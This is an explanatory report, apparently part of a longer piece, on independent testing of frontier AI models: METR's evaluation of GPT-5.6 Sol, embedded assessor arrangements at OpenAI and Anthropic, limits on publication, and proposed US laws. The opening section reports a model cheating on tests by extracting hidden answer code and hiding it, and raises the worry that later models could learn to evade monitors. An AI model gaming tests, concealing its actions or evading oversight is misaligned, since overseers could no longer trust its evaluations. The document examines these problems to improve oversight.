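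An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that even experienced testers can learn little from testing the final version of a model. METR (2026) had access to the final model, a version without safeguards and the raw chain of thought. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how many hours a human expert would need for software tasks that the model can complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

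| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of existing ones, but it based this partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

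METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so visibly. OpenAI had caught the model cheating and hiding what it had done, and had told METR about incidents inside the company, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. But METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because repeated training could have taught that model to evade the monitors. METR argued that ordinary testing before release could not rule this out, and that outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

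Astra, released about ten weeks later, fits that description because it never pursued the off-limits targets in OpenAI's honeypots. METR's argument shows why a developer can't answer the objection simply by publishing better scores, but it isn't evidence that Astra had learned to hide its behaviour.

Developers still need to test the final version, because earlier versions may lack the classifiers and account limits that the public will face. UK AISI suggests also testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for example when it overtakes the best existing models during training, when the developer gives it new tools, or when outside research reveals ways to improve its performance.

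OpenAI has accepted much of the argument for earlier scrutiny. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants outsiders to assess its safety cases at every stage from training to public release. These assessors would check whether the evidence supports each claim, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training had rewarded deception. Other assessors would attack the safeguards with partial inside knowledge.

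### Developers control their own testers

Earlier access is much less useful if the company being examined can limit what testers look at or publish. The company may also be paying the testers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology that surveyed AI companies, that it had paid some of its outside testers but that payment did not depend on what they found. This protects a tester's fee after a bad result, but a harsh report could still make the company less likely to hire that tester again.

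Anthropic has acknowledged the problem while adding to it. In September 2026 it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company, which is known as embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but considers pooled or government funding better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology. A pooled fund would make testers' income less dependent on any one developer, but somebody would still have to decide who receives the money.

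Control over publication has been the more visible problem. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore told readers that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight", though it also called the evaluation an excellent step forward.

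Anthropic had even broader rights over a review of part of its August 2026 risk report. It could redact any passage or veto the whole review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. These two cases are evidence that the companies used their powers with restraint, but they can't show what would happen after a very damaging finding. A review that a company had vetoed would probably never become public.

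METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied several companies. Participants saw a draft a week before publication. METR did not need their approval to publish, though any company could have withdrawn earlier for any reason. Participants could also redact private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

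In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). This improves on the earlier terms because a reader might lose some of the evidence but would still learn what METR concluded.

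### What OpenAI's four agreements allow

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four groups of assessors. The terms of access vary considerably.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
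| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Problems that arise during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, and records of its training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar faults | Six weeks with a few models, at least one of them for internal use only, and selected tests and transcripts |

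This is much more access than outside testers usually get, and it allows checks that neither METR nor Apollo could do by prompting a finished model. METR can look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed and set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Apollo can compare what happened during training with what OpenAI's monitors reported.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the limits on outside assessment. OpenAI approves the people who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of private information, and Transluce may not publish results about models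 that OpenAI uses only internally.

The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves part of the timing objection unanswered. Apollo wanted outsiders to examine models before release because those models can already do harm inside the company. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but the public will not see what it finds. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so someone with authority over the company should learn of a serious problem, but outsiders will have to trust the committee to act on it.

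OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that Apollo can use information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can't publish the claim. It can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that is hardest for an outsider to get from documents. NPR reports that Apollo must also tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in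 advance.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential. Transluce has a similar right. It will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These rights make it much harder for a company to present a narrow review as a full inspection, though the restrictions remain.

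Goodfire's role differs because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also noted a report that Goodfire had rejected OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which is some evidence that it values its independence. He welcomed the four agreements as voluntary steps with credible partners, but argued that they fall well short of Altman's promise. On the published terms, he is right, but OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

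### What wider access costs

Some of these restrictions protect more than a company's reputation. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of its training and computing, is commercially sensitive. Apollo Research proposes that an independent group review the private material and publish only its conclusion. The public would then get a judgement from someone with no stake in the product, without competitors seeing the material. But readers would have to trust the reviewer instead of checking the evidence, so it matters a great deal how the reviewer is paid and what it is allowed to publish.

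Apollo admits that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders can. It argues that outside specialists can partly make up for this disadvantage by studying one problem, such as scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims), at several companies. This works only if many developers grant them access.

Testers have secrets too, such as the questions in a held-out test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that any arrangement for external evaluation has to protect both sides. Evaluators who run their own tests on a developer's devices, as Transluce may, will face this problem.

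Each additional person with deep access to a model also gives thieves another possible way to steal it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to see more than a model's answers, but that providing this access remotely requires technical protections for both the developer's data and the evaluator's. Working on site with company equipment reduces the risk of theft but makes evaluators more dependent on the company.

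The tests themselves can go wrong. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes cases in which models that the security lab was testing acted on the real internet while apparently treating it as a simulation. Irregular traced most of the problems to poor control of internet access and promised new procedures. A developer therefore has to check an outside laboratory's containment before handing over a model without safeguards. The incidents aren't a reason to prefer a developer's tests to an outsider's, because OpenAI's agents had caused damage in much the same way.

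The other drawback is delay, because OpenAI's principles give a developer time to fix a flaw before an assessor publishes it. This is sensible, since early publication could help attackers, but frontier models now change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and outsiders were testing GPT-6.2 Astra by December. Apollo's study will take four months, longer than that interval, so its findings about particular models may be out of date when they appear. Findings about monitoring or training methods should stay relevant for longer, which is another reason to examine the company as well as the model.

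A reasonable compromise is to give outsiders deeper access to riskier models. A small update to a familiar model may need only ordinary tests, while a much more capable model justifies the expense of letting outsiders examine its training and internal workings.

### Who can make a developer wait?

A developer can ignore even the best-informed voluntary assessor. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) makes this complaint about OpenAI, which released GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could verify the final safeguards. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fixes worked. Transformer argued that this might have been acceptable in 2023 but no longer was, given what the models could do. OpenAI had some evidence from its contractors' attacks, but UK AISI had no power to make the company wait for another test.

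In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Experts can find serious jailbreaks in that time, since UK AISI has found some within hours. But it may not be enough time for several rounds of the government reporting a flaw, the developer retraining the model and the government testing it again.

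The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one in practice. It had used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies that saw a competitor lose its best product overnight may not feel free to decline a voluntary test.

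The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, but the system lacks features that a licence normally has. A company applying for a licence can usually find out what standard it must meet and how to appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. The US government may therefore have considerable power over releases while giving the public little assurance, because outsiders cannot tell what a model has passed.

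Companies also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its four agreements fulfill that pledge. The accord has the same weakness as the testing framework because the companies still negotiate how much the evaluators can see.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress for stronger rules. None had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in place.

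| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Advanced models would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for some unintended actions by models, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

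The MONITOR Act would change the break-fix cycle most directly, because a regulator could refuse to approve a model until an outside team had tested its final safeguards. A case like GPT-5.5 would then delay the release instead of appearing as a caveat in the system card. The SAFE AI Act would do more to improve the timing and independence of testing, because government evaluators could observe a model during development without depending on the company for future contracts.

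Requiring approval before release might also make defenders wait longer for tools that find and repair software flaws. A cautious regulator could hold back useful models because officials expect more blame for a disaster than for a delay. The regulator would also need a standard for when a model is safe enough, which developers have not settled. A law can give somebody the authority to set that standard, but the measurements needed to set it would still be missing.

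Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than eight months, so the first models government evaluators examine under the act could be several generations newer than the ones that prompted it.
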